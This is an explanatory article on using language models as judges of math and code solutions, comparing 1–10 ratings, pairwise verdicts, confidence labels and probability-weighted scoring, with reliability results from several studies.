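# Language models as judges of reasoning: 1–10 ratings, pairwise verdicts with confidence labels, and how reliable each is

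## What a judge of solutions is asked to do

A judge of solutions is a language model prompted to evaluate attempts at a problem that has a right answer, usually in mathematics or programming. A language model normally writes these attempts, called candidate solutions, and often the same model judges them. Two formats are most common. In a pointwise rating, the judge receives one candidate solution and returns a score, commonly a whole number from 1 to 10. In a pairwise verdict, it receives two and names the better one, sometimes with a confidence label, which is a word, number or probability for how likely the verdict is to be correct.

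In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) used the term "LLM-as-a-judge" for having a large language model (LLM) rate chatbots, which they hoped would be a cheaper substitute for human ratings. Their strongest judge, OpenAI's GPT-4, agreed with human experts on 85% of the votes in which neither side called a tie, while two humans agreed with each other on 81%.

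### Why a judge is needed

A language model that attempts the same hard problem ten times will usually write ten different solutions, some right and some wrong. Pass@1 is the chance that a single attempt is correct, and pass@N, also called coverage, is the chance that at least one of N attempts is correct. If every attempt succeeded independently with probability s, pass@N would equal 1 − (1 − s)^N.

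Real pass@N is lower because problems differ in difficulty. If a model always solves one problem and never solves another, the average s is 0.5 and the formula gives 99.9% for ten attempts, but the true figure stays at 50%. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, prove that the formula is in general an upper limit. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, reports a measured average solve rate of 27% on problems from the MATH benchmark for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small older model. The formula predicts 96% for ten attempts, but the solve rates of the individual problems give 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems.

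Still, 61% is more than twice 27%, and gains of this kind are common. In *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024), one model solved 15.9% of the software issues in the benchmark SWE-bench Lite with one attempt and 56% with 250. Much stronger models gain too. *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation* (Buvanesh, Rouissi and colleagues, 2026) reports that moving from pass@1 to pass@5 on Terminal-Bench 4, a set of command-line tasks, adds 13.0 percentage points for GPT-6 Astra and 20.9 for Claude Fable 5.1.

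A user, though, wants a single correct solution. Iyengar writes the chance of success as the probability that a correct candidate exists times the probability that the system selects it when it does. If pass@N is 90% and selection succeeds in 60% of those cases, the user receives a correct solution 54% of the time. Picking at random brings the average back to pass@1, so the extra sampling provides no benefit. The usual remedy is best-of-N selection, which samples N solutions and keeps the one the judge ranks highest, though its accuracy still falls short of pass@N.

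Problems in some domains need no judge because they have a sound automatic check. Bay and Yearick list these domains: code with a test suite, formal proofs with a proof assistant (a program that verifies each step), and numerical answers with a key. Most tasks have no such check. Test suites are also finite, so a wrong program can pass one, and people don't have an answer key for a question they haven't yet answered.

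Another option is majority voting, which keeps the most common final answer and needs no judge. Singh, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *V1* that this works only where answers are easy to compare; two correct programs rarely match line for line. Majority voting also fails when the most common answer is wrong. Buvanesh and colleagues describe a problem from the HMMT mathematics competition for which 45 of a model's 128 solutions reached the correct answer and 67 reached the same incorrect one, so the vote selected the incorrect answer. A good judge could still have picked one of the 45 correct solutions.

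### Example: one problem in both formats

In a problem from Zheng and colleagues, Benjamin buys 5 science-fiction novels at $20 each, 3 history books at $30 each and 2 philosophy books at $45 each, and the task is to find how much he spends. The three subtotals are $100, $90 and $90, so the answer is $280. Suppose one candidate solution gives $280, and another finds the same subtotals but adds them up to $295. A pair like this, with one correct and one incorrect solution, is called a mixed pair. A judge's choice matters most on mixed pairs.

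The table shows how a judge might handle them. Its outputs are invented to show the mechanics.

| | Pointwise, first call | Pointwise, second call | Pairwise, single call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | The problem and the $280 solution | The problem and the $295 solution | The problem, the $280 solution as A and the $295 solution as B |
| Written reasoning | The subtotals add up to 280. The answer matches. | The subtotals add up to 280, not 295. | Both solutions find 100, 90 and 90. Only A adds them correctly. |
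| Final line | Rating: 10 | Rating: 1 | Better: A. Confidence: high |
| What the program stores | 10 | 1 | A wins, high confidence |

The input to each call also contains instructions. In their mathematics prompt, Singh and colleagues tell the judge to act as a contest grader, extract the final answer, check it, write out the reasoning and finish with a rating in a fixed format. The prompt defines 10 as certainly correct, 8 as very likely correct, 5 as uncertain, 3 as likely incorrect and 1 as certainly incorrect.

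The program that receives the output ignores the reasoning. It searches for the word "Rating" followed by a whole number, checks that the number is between 1 and 10, and stores it. For pairwise output, it looks for the letter and the confidence label, then matches the letter to the solution it stands for. If the judge ends with "I would give this nine out of ten", or runs out of space before the final line, the search finds nothing and the result is a parse failure, even if the judge's conclusion is clear to a human reader.

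A joint rating falls between the two formats. The judge receives two or more solutions in the same prompt and scores each one separately. Singh and colleagues do this with pairs. They count the higher-rated solution as the winner and equal ratings as a tie, and they use the size of the difference in place of a confidence label. In a forced choice, by contrast, the judge is not allowed to answer "tie".

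Zheng and colleagues asked GPT-4 to judge two answers to the bookshop problem, $115 and $295, both of them incorrect. GPT-4 found the three subtotals correctly, wrote that they came to $295, and chose that answer. When the researchers asked it to solve the problem by itself, it correctly answered $280. Seeing the wrong answer had led it to add incorrectly. Today's models are far better at arithmetic, so the example is useful mainly for showing that a model can solve a problem and still misjudge someone else's solution.

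### Tokens, temperature and greedy decoding

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a probability for every token that could come next, and a decoding rule picks one. Suppose a judge has written its reasoning and the next token is the rating, with probability 0.6 on "8", 0.3 on "9" and 0.1 on "3".

Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so the rating is 8. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, so it would produce an 8 about six times in ten and a 3 about one time in ten. A setting called temperature, T, controls the spread of the draw by raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling the results to add up to 1. At T = 1 the probabilities don't change. At T = 0.5 the three probabilities become about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. As T approaches 0, the probability of the most probable token approaches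 1, which is why developers usually request greedy decoding by setting the temperature to 0.

The reasoning before the rating is also generated token by token, so two sampled calls can reason differently and reach the final line with very different probabilities for each score. Researchers use different temperature settings. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025), a study of programs and models that check mathematical answers, ran most of the checkers with greedy decoding. Singh and colleagues used a temperature of 0.6 for code and 1.0 for mathematics.

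A single rating also discards information. In the example, the 8 leaves out the 0.3 probability on "9" and the 0.1 on "3", while the probability-weighted average, 7.8, includes all three scores. Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026) score solutions with such averages in *LLM-as-a-Verifier*. They report that an ordinary judge, which keeps only the most probable score, produced ties in 27% of comparisons on an earlier version of Terminal-Bench.

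### Judging with a reference answer and without one

*VerifyBench* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes systems that score a candidate solution given only the problem from systems that also receive a known correct answer. A system that has the correct answer only needs to compare the solution with it. *From Accuracy to Robustness* includes a prompt telling GPT-4o that it need not answer the question itself, only decide whether two answers are equivalent.

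A simple program can get even that comparison wrong. *Hybrid Reinforcement* (2025) describes a problem whose answer is a list of ten whole numbers. A model gave the right numbers, but in a different order and split into two groups, and two of three rule-based checkers rejected its answer. Yan and colleagues compared rule-based checking with language model judges on 2,000 solutions, half of them correct. A widely used rule-based checker classified 66.95% correctly, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The best language model judge, with the reference answer in its prompt, reached 95.85%.

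Those high figures do not carry over to best-of-N selection on new problems, where the judge must work out what is right without a reference. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) cites evidence that judges without a reference tend to overrate wrong answers. According to the same paper, a judge that relies on references alone gives low scores to correct answers that the reference omits.

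A designer can also have the judge produce its own reference answer. Zheng and colleagues tested this with GPT-4 on ten mathematics questions, showing the candidate answers in both orders. With the ordinary prompt, GPT-4 called an incorrect answer correct in 14 of 20 judgments. Telling it to solve the problem first, within the same output, cut this to 6. Having it solve the problem in a separate call, then including that answer in the prompt as a reference, cut it to 3. Twenty judgments are very few, but the results are consistent with the bookshop example, since the separate call kept the candidates' mistakes out of the judge's own working. The method can only help to the extent that the judge can solve the problem.

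### Judging correctness and judging preference

A "better" answer can mean one that people prefer or one that is correct. In their general prompt, Zheng and colleagues ask the judge which answer is better in helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail. That question has no answer key, so they measured the judge by its agreement with people. Correctness doesn't depend on taste, so a researcher testing a judge of correctness withholds the true answers from it and counts how many of its judgments match them.

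This affects how well evidence from one setting applies to the other. A fuller, more polished explanation may deserve to win a chat comparison, but if its answer is wrong, it should lose to a terse, correct solution when the judge is assessing correctness. In their mathematics prompt, Singh and colleagues accordingly tell the judge to grade only the final answer and give no credit for method or rigour.

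A correct final answer does not prove that the reasoning behind it was correct. *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (2026) reports a blinded audit of selected solutions with the right numerical answer, in which only a small fraction had a defensible derivation. Most accuracy figures for judges of mathematics are based on final answers, so they provide little evidence of whether a judge can tell a sound argument from one that reached the right answer by luck.

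### Four choices for the designer

Anyone who builds a judge has to choose its format, the order of the solutions, the decoding settings, and how to handle ties and failures.

The format can reverse a judgment. On the HMMT problem above, Buvanesh and colleagues tested a judge on an incorrect solution that assumed three unknowns were greater than 1, although the problem required only that they be positive. The judge gave this solution a 10 in 19 of 20 trials when rating it alone, but a 1 or a 2 in 17 of 20 when rating it in random groups of four. This solution was chosen as an illustration, but disagreement between formats is not rare. Wang, Song and colleagues (2025) found in *TrustJudge* that one judge's ratings and pairwise verdicts conflicted on 23.32% of pairs. Their material was mostly chat, and they counted equal ratings followed by a clear verdict as a conflict.

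When a prompt contains more than one solution, the judgment may change with the order of the solutions, which is called position bias. The designer can randomise the order or make a second call with the order reversed.

The designer chooses the decoding temperature and the number of calls. One greedy call uses little compute and is mostly repeatable. Several sampled calls use more compute, and the designer needs a rule for combining their results, such as averaging the ratings or taking a vote over the verdicts.

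The designer may allow ties, forbid them, or create them by rule, as Zheng and colleagues did when they called a pair tied if the judge picked different winners in the two orders. The designer also needs a rule for outputs that the program cannot parse, and this rule changes the reported accuracy. Suppose a judge handles 100 mixed pairs, gets 80 right and 10 wrong, and returns 10 outputs that cannot be parsed. Its accuracy is 89% if the researcher drops those 10, 85% on average if a coin toss decides them, and 80% if they count as errors.

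## Rating one solution from 1 to 10

When a model rates sixteen candidate solutions one at a time, each call includes only one of them. The ratings are therefore comparable only if a 7 in one call means the same as a 7 in another.

### What the number measures

The prompt's wording is the judge's only guide to what each number means, and Singh and colleagues word their scales differently for mathematics and code. The mathematics scale describes how sure the judge is about the final answer. For code, they tell the judge to act as an expert reviewer, trace the program by hand on test cases, including unusual ones, and give higher scores to robust, fault-tolerant programs. They define only three of the ten scores on the code scale, with 10 meaning correct and robust, 5 borderline and 1 incorrect.

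The mathematics rating is close to a probability of correctness, although the prompt doesn't specify whether an 8, "very likely correct", means 80% or 95%. The code rating mixes correctness with quality. A judge could reasonably give a 7 to a program that passes every test but would crash on badly formatted input, and a 9 to a carefully written program with a hidden bug. A 5, "borderline", is also hard to interpret because the benchmark counts a program as correct only if it passes every test. It could mean uncertainty about whether the program is correct, or confidence that it almost works.

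Best-of-N selection uses only the order of the ratings within one problem, so an 8 can stand for an 80% or a 95% chance of being correct, as long as solutions with higher ratings are more likely to be correct. But a fixed cut-off, such as accepting every solution rated 8 or above, requires ratings to have a stable meaning. Singh and colleagues argue that isolated ratings lack one. They draw on statistical models of choice, in which people's choices between items reveal an order but don't fix a unique scale. This argument applies better to preferences than to correctness, because a solution is right or wrong whatever the alternatives are. The probability that it is correct therefore provides a natural scale, and experiments can test whether a judge's ratings follow it.

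Training a judge to rate solutions does not necessarily make its ratings match the probability that a solution is correct. Singh and colleagues also trained a small model as a judge. They converted each rating to a number v between 0 and 1 and compared it with y, which is 1 for a correct solution and 0 for an incorrect one. The reward was 1 − |v − y| if the difference was at most 0.2, and zero otherwise. Suppose a solution has a 70% chance of being correct. Then v = 1 earns 0.7 on average and v = 0 earns 0.3, but v = 0.7 earns nothing, because it is more than 0.2 away from both possible values of y. The judge therefore maximizes its expected reward by giving a 10. They added the 0.2 limit because, without it, the model learned to give every solution a safe middle score. The limit prevents this but rewards extreme ratings over ratings that match the probability.

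### Bunching at the top

A judge that finds no mistakes in a solution is likely to give it a 10. A 10 is the right rating for a correct solution, so this is a problem only when incorrect solutions also receive a 10. Singh and colleagues call this score saturation and illustrate it with problems from the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench. For each problem, a small open model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, wrote 16 solutions and then rated each one.

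One problem supplies a list of group sizes and a list of elements, and the program must find the first element that divides each group's size exactly. Only 4 of the 16 solutions were correct, but the judge gave a 10 to 12 solutions, of which three were correct and nine incorrect. It gave the fourth correct solution a 3. Picking at random among the 12 top-rated solutions would succeed 25% of the time, the same as picking among all 16, so the ratings did not help. The selection program took the first solution on the list, which was incorrect. That solution tries every element on every group, which takes too long on large inputs but gives the right output on small examples, so a judge tracing small examples by hand would find nothing wrong with it.

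The other problem asks for the best way to change blocks in a string of zeros and ones. Only one of the 16 solutions was correct. The judge gave it an 8, and gave a 10 to an incorrect solution that mishandled the ends of the string. Singh and colleagues suggest that the correct solution may have lost points for being longer. A tie-breaking rule would not have helped, because the incorrect solution had the higher rating.

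Low ratings can be in the wrong order too. On a harder problem, the judge gave the two correct solutions a 3 and a 4, and an incorrect one a 6. The researchers picked all these examples as illustrations, and in each one a small model was judging its own work, so the examples don't show how often such failures happen. Tie rates are more informative. Kwok and colleagues had a much stronger model, GPT-5.5, score pairs of attempts at command-line tasks from 1 to 10, and it gave the successful and the failed attempt equal scores in 10.9% of pairs.

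### Averaging over the token probabilities

Some ties occur only because the program keeps a single number from each call. Suppose that when the judge reaches the rating for solution P, it has probability 0.5 on "10", 0.3 on "8" and 0.2 on "5". For solution Q, it has 0.6 on "10" and 0.4 on "2". The most probable rating, or mode, is 10 in both cases, so greedy decoding produces a tie. The probability-weighted means are different:

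- P: 10 × 0.5 + 8 × 0.3 + 5 × 0.2 = 8.4
- Q: 10 × 0.6 + 2 × 0.4 = 6.8

The mean favours P because Q has a substantial chance of a very low score. Using the mean assumes that the distances between scores are meaningful. If an 8 and a 5 both meant that the program fails at least one test, P would have a 50% chance of being correct and Q a 60% chance, so Q would be the better choice.

Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, compared the mean with the mode and several other rules. One is a risk-averse mean, which subtracts a penalty for the spread of scores below the mean. Another draws one rating at random for each solution and calculates which solution is more likely to get the higher one. The table applies these rules to P and Q.

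| Rule | P | Q | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mode | 10 | 10 | Tie |
| Mean | 8.4 | 6.8 | P wins |
| Risk-averse mean | 6.9 | 3.8 | P wins |
| Chance of the higher random draw | 40% | 30% | P wins |

The researchers tested four judges from 2024, GPT-4o and three small open models, on a scale from 1 to 9. Most of their data concerned preferences between chat answers. Across pairwise and pointwise judging, the mean was more accurate than the mode in 92 of 120 comparisons. Some of the largest gains came from pointwise ratings on the Reasoning part of the benchmark RewardBench, which covers mathematics and code and so comes closest to judging correctness. Using the mean instead of the mode there raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 80.3% to 88.0% and Llama-3.1-8B's from 64.8% to 81.9%. The risk-averse mean added little. Over the whole of RewardBench, GPT-4o scored 88.4% with it and 88.0% with the ordinary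 mean.

Ties account for most of the mode's disadvantage compared with the mean. Wang and colleagues counted a tie as half a correct answer. On the whole of RewardBench, GPT-4o's modes tied on 17% of pairs, and the mean was 72% accurate on those pairs. Scoring 72% instead of 50% on them adds about 3.7 percentage points to overall accuracy, and the full difference between mean and mode was 4.0. Random tie-breaking would have earned only 50% on those pairs, so the token probabilities contained information about which answer was better.

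Asking the judge for a finer score is not an adequate substitute. Changing the scale to 1–99 made GPT-4o's modes tie slightly more often, on 20% of pairs, and lowered their accuracy from 84.0% to 81.7%. Llama's modes tied less often, but their accuracy hardly changed.

### How written reasoning narrows the distribution

If the written analysis ends with "the solution is correct", almost all the probability will be on "10", even if the judge could easily have noticed a bug and written a different analysis. For example, if the judge would find the bug in 40% of its attempts, a single call usually ends in a near-certain 10 or a near-certain 2. The developer can see the uncertainty only by comparing several calls.

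Wang and colleagues found that the standard deviation of GPT-4o's score distribution fell from about 0.8 points on the nine-point scale when it gave a rating immediately to about 0.3 when it wrote a brief explanation first. Removing the explanation raised pointwise accuracy on RewardBench by an average of 6.5 percentage points when the distribution's mean was used as the score, but only 1.4 when the mode was used. Nearly all of this improvement came from the small judges, while GPT-4o's accuracy with the mean rose only from 87.4% to 88.0%.

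These results do not justify removing the reasoning from a judge of hard mathematics. The explanations were brief, and a judge that needs a long calculation to check an answer can't rate it usefully until it has done the calculation. In the small test by Zheng and colleagues, GPT-4 made far fewer grading errors when it solved the problem first. A developer can keep the reasoning and still measure uncertainty by sampling several analyses and averaging their scores.

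### Finer scales, repeated calls and separate criteria

Kwok and colleagues combine the probability-weighted mean with repeated calls and several criteria. Their judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, evaluates the full record of an AI agent's work on a task, including its commands and their output. They call this record a trajectory and write its score as

R(x, τ) = (1 / CK) · Σ_c Σ_k Σ_g p(v_g | x, c, τ) · φ(v_g)

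Here x is the task and τ is the trajectory. The innermost sum multiplies the probability p of each score token v_g by its numerical value φ(v_g) and adds the results over the G levels of the scale. The other sums run over C criteria and K repeated calls, and dividing by CK gives the average. Most of the paper's selection experiments use three criteria and eight repetitions, so each score in them is the average of 24 probability-weighted means.

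The judge rates on a 20-level scale, using letters instead of numbers so that the program can read a probability for each level. The formula contains only one trajectory, but each prompt shows two, and the program reads a separate distribution for each trajectory. Because the two are rated together, the results may not fully apply to solutions rated alone.

The researchers used 200 trajectories from Terminal-Bench 2 to measure how often the judge scored a successful trajectory above a failed one for the same task.

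| What changed | From | To |
|---|---|---|
| Score tokens, from 1 to 20 | 73.1% | 77.5% |
| Repeated calls, from 1 to 16 | 74.7% | 77.5% |
| Criteria, from any one to all three | 75.2–76.4% | 78.3% |

The one-token setting presumably means that the program reads only the most probable score, since a scale with one level could not separate any pair. The three criteria are whether the trajectory meets every requirement of the task, whether its output has the expected form, and whether the logs contain no signs of failure. All the gains are small for a sample of this size. With 200 independent judgments, an accuracy near 75% would have a standard error of about 3 percentage points, although testing every setting on the same trajectories removes some of that noise.

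Averaging repeated ratings helps an ordinary judge partly by breaking ties. Averaging 16 calls reduced the tie rate of discrete scores from 27% to 5.5%. Probability-weighted scores never tied, and a single one was about as accurate as the average of 16 discrete scores.

One example shows that removing ties also has a downside. The task was to speed up a slow database query without changing its output. The successful agent waited five minutes for the original query to finish and compared its output directly with the new query's. The failed agent never completed that check on the original database. Kwok and colleagues had the judge score this pair 100 times.

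| Score | Correct order | Tie | Wrong order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most probable score, 5 levels | 12 | 88 | 0 |
| Weighted mean, 5 levels | 69 | 0 | 31 |
| Weighted mean, 20 levels | 77 | 0 | 23 |

If a coin toss settled the 88 ties, using the discrete score would select the successful trajectory about 56 times in 100, so the weighted mean is better when a system has to pick one. However, the discrete score never put the pair in the wrong order, so a system that can break ties by running the programs or asking a person might do better with it on a pair like this one.

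### When the token probabilities are unavailable

According to Kwok and colleagues, developers cannot see token probabilities for some leading models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. In their workaround, GPT-5.5 first analyses the pair of trajectories and scores each from 1 to 10. The program then sends the task, the trajectories and this analysis to Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose token probabilities are available, and calculates the weighted means from those probabilities.

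With one call to each model, this workaround increased accuracy from 74.9% for GPT-5.5's own scores to 80.1% and eliminated ties, which had made up 10.9% of comparisons. Most or all of the increase could come from the researchers' decision to count every tie as an error. Breaking ties at random would have resolved about half of them correctly and raised the accuracy of GPT-5.5's own scores to about 80.3%. After 16 calls, the workaround reached 81.2%, while GPT-5.5's own scores with random tie-breaking would have reached about 81.6%. The experiment therefore provides no evidence that the second model adds information about which trajectory succeeded. GPT-5.5's analysis does seem valuable, since Gemini 2.5 Flash alone reached only 74.7% with one call.

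### Grading mathematics written by people

*RealMath-Eval* (Mao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on solutions written by people rather than by models, as in the experiments above. It used 224 handwritten high-school exam answers, converted to text, with 16 answers for each of 14 problems on topics such as trigonometry and sequences. Experts marked the answers step by step. Each judge received the problem, the student's answer and a reference solution with the points for each step, and had to reason before giving a total mark.

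This mark measures the quality of a written argument, including its partial successes, so assigning it differs from estimating whether a final answer is correct. For comparison, the researchers had various language models answer the same problems in the role of a student, and experts marked those 224 answers the same way.

| Judge | Student answers: exact mark | Student answers: off by 2 or more | Model answers: exact mark | Model answers: off by 2 or more |
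|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 37.9% | 26.3% | 57.8% | 17.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37.7% | 28.7% | 67.6% | 12.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.9% | 41.1% | 51.6% | 26.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 25.9% | 48.7% | 37.4% | 43.4% |

A second person who marked 50 of the student answers gave the same mark as the experts 82% of the time and never differed by 2 points or more, so the marking scheme was clear enough for people to apply consistently. All four judges did better on answers written by models, although DeepSeek-V3.2 was unreliable on both kinds. The model-written answers are the more relevant test for best-of-N selection, and choosing a correct solution does not require an exact mark. But these judges had a reference solution, which a judge of new problems lacks.

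In the detailed examples, the judges were too generous. One student made an algebra mistake in the second line of a trigonometry problem, and the experts gave the answer 2 out of 14. Gemini 3 Pro flagged the mistake as major but still gave 11, because it awarded points for later steps that followed correctly from the wrong expression. Another student found the right area for a triangle but left out required steps. The experts gave 9, while Gemini treated the missing algebra as done and gave 14. Gemini's score was off by at least 2 points on 64 student answers. Mao and colleagues attributed 26 of these differences to disagreements over how heavily to penalise a mistake, 20 to gaps in the logic and 18 to missing steps or unconventional presentation.

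The instructions may have contributed to this generosity. The researchers told the judges to award partial credit and to reward correct reasoning even if its presentation could be better, while the experts deducted points for steps that students had not written down. When the researchers told the judge to verify every step first, Gemini's share of marks off by at least 2 points rose from 28.7% to 34.8%. The researchers also included two marked answers to the same problem in the prompt, one with a high mark and one with a low mark, which should have made the experts' standard clearer. Gemini still gave the exact mark for only 38.3% of student answers, and Qwen for 39.3%.

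Untidy writing does not explain much of the difficulty either. Mao and colleagues took 72 student answers that the judge had graded badly and rewrote them in a textbook style, keeping the mathematics and its errors unchanged. It was still off by at least 2 points on 88.9% of them. They suggest that students' reasoning is less familiar to language models. In their tests, other models found the steps in students' mistakes harder to predict than those in models' mistakes. This fits the difference in grading accuracy but does not establish that unfamiliarity causes the errors.

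## Comparing two solutions and stating a winner

A pairwise judge receives the problem and both solutions in one prompt, so it can compare the solutions where they disagree, unlike a judge that rates one solution at a time. Designers have asked pairwise judges for several kinds of answer, from a single letter to a probability.

### What each format returns

The simplest way to state a winner is with a letter. One prompt in *Calibrating LLM Judges* (Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) has the judge write out its reasoning and finish with A or B. *Teach-to-Reason* (2026) uses the same kind of forced choice for exam questions about chest X-rays, where the judge is given the official answer and picks the better of two explanations. A forced choice always produces a winner, but the letter doesn't show how close the decision was. *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* (Guan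 and Du, 2026) also lets the judge answer "no preference", because two solutions can be equally right or equally wrong, and forcing a choice between them would add noise.

A designer can also ask for a confidence label. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) has the judge answer A, B or TIE and add a confidence from 1 to 5, of which the prompt defines only 5, as very confident. The prompt permits a tie only if the two responses are "truly indistinguishable". Because the material was chat, the judge is told to decide by relevance, helpfulness, clarity and completeness. These criteria omit correctness, so anyone reusing the prompt for mathematics would need to change them. *OpenDeepThink* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026) uses a more suitable criterion. Its judge compares two programs and picks the one more likely to pass a programming contest's automatic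 tests. It can also declare a tie, and it gives a short reason for each side.

A graded verdict shows roughly how strongly the judge prefers one answer. In another prompt from Radharapu and colleagues, the judge first writes its own answer to the question, then chooses one of five labels, from "A is significantly better" through "tie" to "B is significantly better", and adds a confidence from 0 to 100. The label describes the size of the difference, while the confidence is the chance that the verdict is right. A judge of essays can be very sure that one is slightly better. In a mixed pair, though, one answer is right and the other is wrong, so "slightly better" has no clear meaning, and a judge may use it to express doubt. The prompt also asks for a confidence from 0 to 100 but gives an example output that ends with "Confidence: 0.85". If the judge copies the example, a program that expects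 a percentage will store a confidence below 1%.

Some designers turn the labels into probabilities. *The Format is the Filter* (Gondara, Novikova and colleagues, 2026) assigns the five verdicts the values v = 2, 1, 0, −1 and −2 and calculates A's chance of winning as 1 / (1 + e^(−v)). A strong win for A becomes 88%, a slight win 73% and a tie 50%. These percentages come from the formula, not from the judge.

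In the joint ratings that Singh and colleagues use, the gap between the scores stands for confidence, so a 6 against a 5 is only a marginal preference. Joint ratings also keep information that a letter discards. Ratings of 9 and 8 suggest that both solutions are right, and ratings of 2 and 1 suggest that both are wrong, although the gap is the same. *JudgeArena* (2026), a software framework for running judges, converts two scores from 0 to 10 into a probability:

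P(B wins) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(s_B − s_A)))

The constant β determines how much each point of difference in the ratings changes the chance of winning. A two-point lead gives B an 88% chance with β = 1 but only 62% with β = 0.25. The percentage therefore means little until someone has fitted β to pairs with known answers.

The judge can also state the probability directly. One of Landesberg's prompts has the judge give the probability that A is better than B as a single number between 0 and 1, with no explanation. A number above 0.5 is a verdict for A. Exactly 0.5 can mean either that the judge rates the solutions as equally good or that it can't tell which is better.

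The table shows invented outputs in these formats for the bookshop problem, where A is the correct $280 solution and B is the incorrect $295 solution.

| Format | Judge's final line | Winner | Strength of preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | A | A | Not stated |
| Choice with ties allowed, plus confidence | A, confidence 4 | A | 4 out of 5 |
| Graded verdict plus confidence | A is significantly better, confidence 95 | A | "Significantly", and 95% |
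| Joint rating | A: 10, B: 2 | A | A gap of 8 points |
| Direct probability | 0.97 | A | 97% |

All these strengths are the judge's own estimates, and judges tend to overstate their confidence.

### Viewing and answering are separate decisions

The terms "pointwise" and "pairwise" each describe both whether the judge sees the solutions together and whether it answers with a number or a choice. These two decisions are independent, so there are four possible combinations.

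| | Answer is a number | Answer is a choice |
|---|---|---|
| Judge sees one solution | Rating from 1 to 10 or from 0 to 100 | Accept or reject |
| Judge sees two or more | Joint rating; probability that A is better | A or B; A, B or tie; graded verdict |

Gondara and colleagues use accept-or-reject verdicts as one of their formats. Guan and Du use them as a baseline. Several judges each approve or reject a solution on one aspect, such as its logic, and the solution with the most approvals wins.

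Some formats fit the table less neatly. A confidence label adds a number that describes the verdict, not either solution. A direct probability describes the pair, so a value of 0.9 does not show whether A is correct. One of the procedures in *Evidence Lock Before Commitment* (2026) falls between the rows because it compares two answers without including both in any one call. Two separate calls each assess one answer, and a third call is given only the two assessments and picks A, B or a tie.

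An experiment that compares isolated 1–10 ratings with A-or-B verdicts changes both the number of solutions the judge sees at once and the type of answer it gives. If the verdicts do better, the reason could be that the judge saw both solutions, or that a choice between two letters leaves fewer ties. Singh and colleagues avoid this problem by using the same 1–10 scale for isolated and joint ratings. However, their main comparison still differs in the number of ratings per solution. With 16 solutions and 16 pairwise calls, each solution receives two ratings on average, while the isolated method gives it one.

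Buvanesh and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of showing the judge several solutions together. They put one, two, four or eight randomly grouped solutions in each prompt, kept the 1–10 scale, and compared the group sizes with equal compute. Rating solutions alone left more errors that persisted across repeated calls. Larger groups did not always help, and on programming problems groups of eight produced more of these errors than smaller groups. The researchers also instruct the judge in their group prompt to compare and contrast the solutions first, so the benefit may come partly from that instruction.

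Guan and Du's test falls in the other column of the table, because judges make choices in both their method and their approval baseline. In their method, the same kinds of single-aspect judges see two solutions and vote for one. The method also adds a knockout tournament and shows each pair in both orders, so seeing the solutions together is again not the only change.

There is less evidence about the second decision. Radharapu and colleagues used letters with Llama judges, joint ratings with Qwen judges and graded verdicts with a GPT judge, so their results don't separate the effect of the answer type from that of the model. Gondara and colleagues kept the prompt's criteria and the decoding fixed while three judges rated 15,406 responses to general instructions, one at a time. They measured how often each judge's top choice was also GPT-4's. For two of the judges, this happened about 50%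 of the time with accept-or-reject answers and about 61% with a 0–100 scale, compared with 36% for random picking. Accept-or-reject answers probably did worse because they left the top place tied for more than three-quarters of the instructions. Agreement with GPT-4 is only indirect evidence of correctness.

### What a second solution adds

The HMMT problem from Buvanesh and colleagues shows how a second solution can help. It asks for the smallest possible value of xyz, where x, y and z are positive real numbers and

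- x^(log₂(yz)) = 2⁸ · 3⁴
- y^(log₂(zx)) = 2⁹ · 3⁶
- z^(log₂(xy)) = 2⁵ · 3¹⁰

Let X, Y and Z be the base-2 logarithms of x, y and z. In logarithms, the first equation is X(Y + Z) = 8 + 4 log₂ 3, and the other two have the same form. Solving them gives x = 4, y = 8 and z = 18, so xyz = 576. But the left side of each equation contains only products of two logarithms, so all three equations remain true if X, Y and Z change sign. This gives a second solution, x = 1/4, y = 1/8 and z = 1/18, so the smallest value of xyz is 1/576.

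The incorrect solution assumed that all three numbers were greater than 1 and answered 576. A judge that substitutes 4, 8 and 18 into the equations will find that every equation holds. The error is a missing case, which is easy to overlook when nothing in the prompt points to it. The judge rated this solution 10 almost every time it saw it alone, but 1 or 2 in most random groups of four. The average rating fell from 9.95 to 2.60.

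Buvanesh and colleagues quote the judge's reasoning from one group, in which three solutions answered 576 and one answered 1/576. The judge noted the disagreement and considered whether the numbers could be smaller than 1. It found that the problem required only positive numbers, checked that case, and rated the three incorrect solutions 1 and the correct one, 1/576, 10.

The judge may examine solutions more closely when their answers disagree. Of the 128 solutions, 45 were correct and 67 answered 576, so three companions drawn at random include at least one correct solution about 73% of the time and at least one answer other than 576 about 86% of the time. The judge gave low ratings in 17 of 20 trials, or 85%, which is close to the second figure. Twenty trials on one problem cannot establish this explanation. If it is right, comparing solutions will not reveal a missing case when every solution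 in the prompt omits it.

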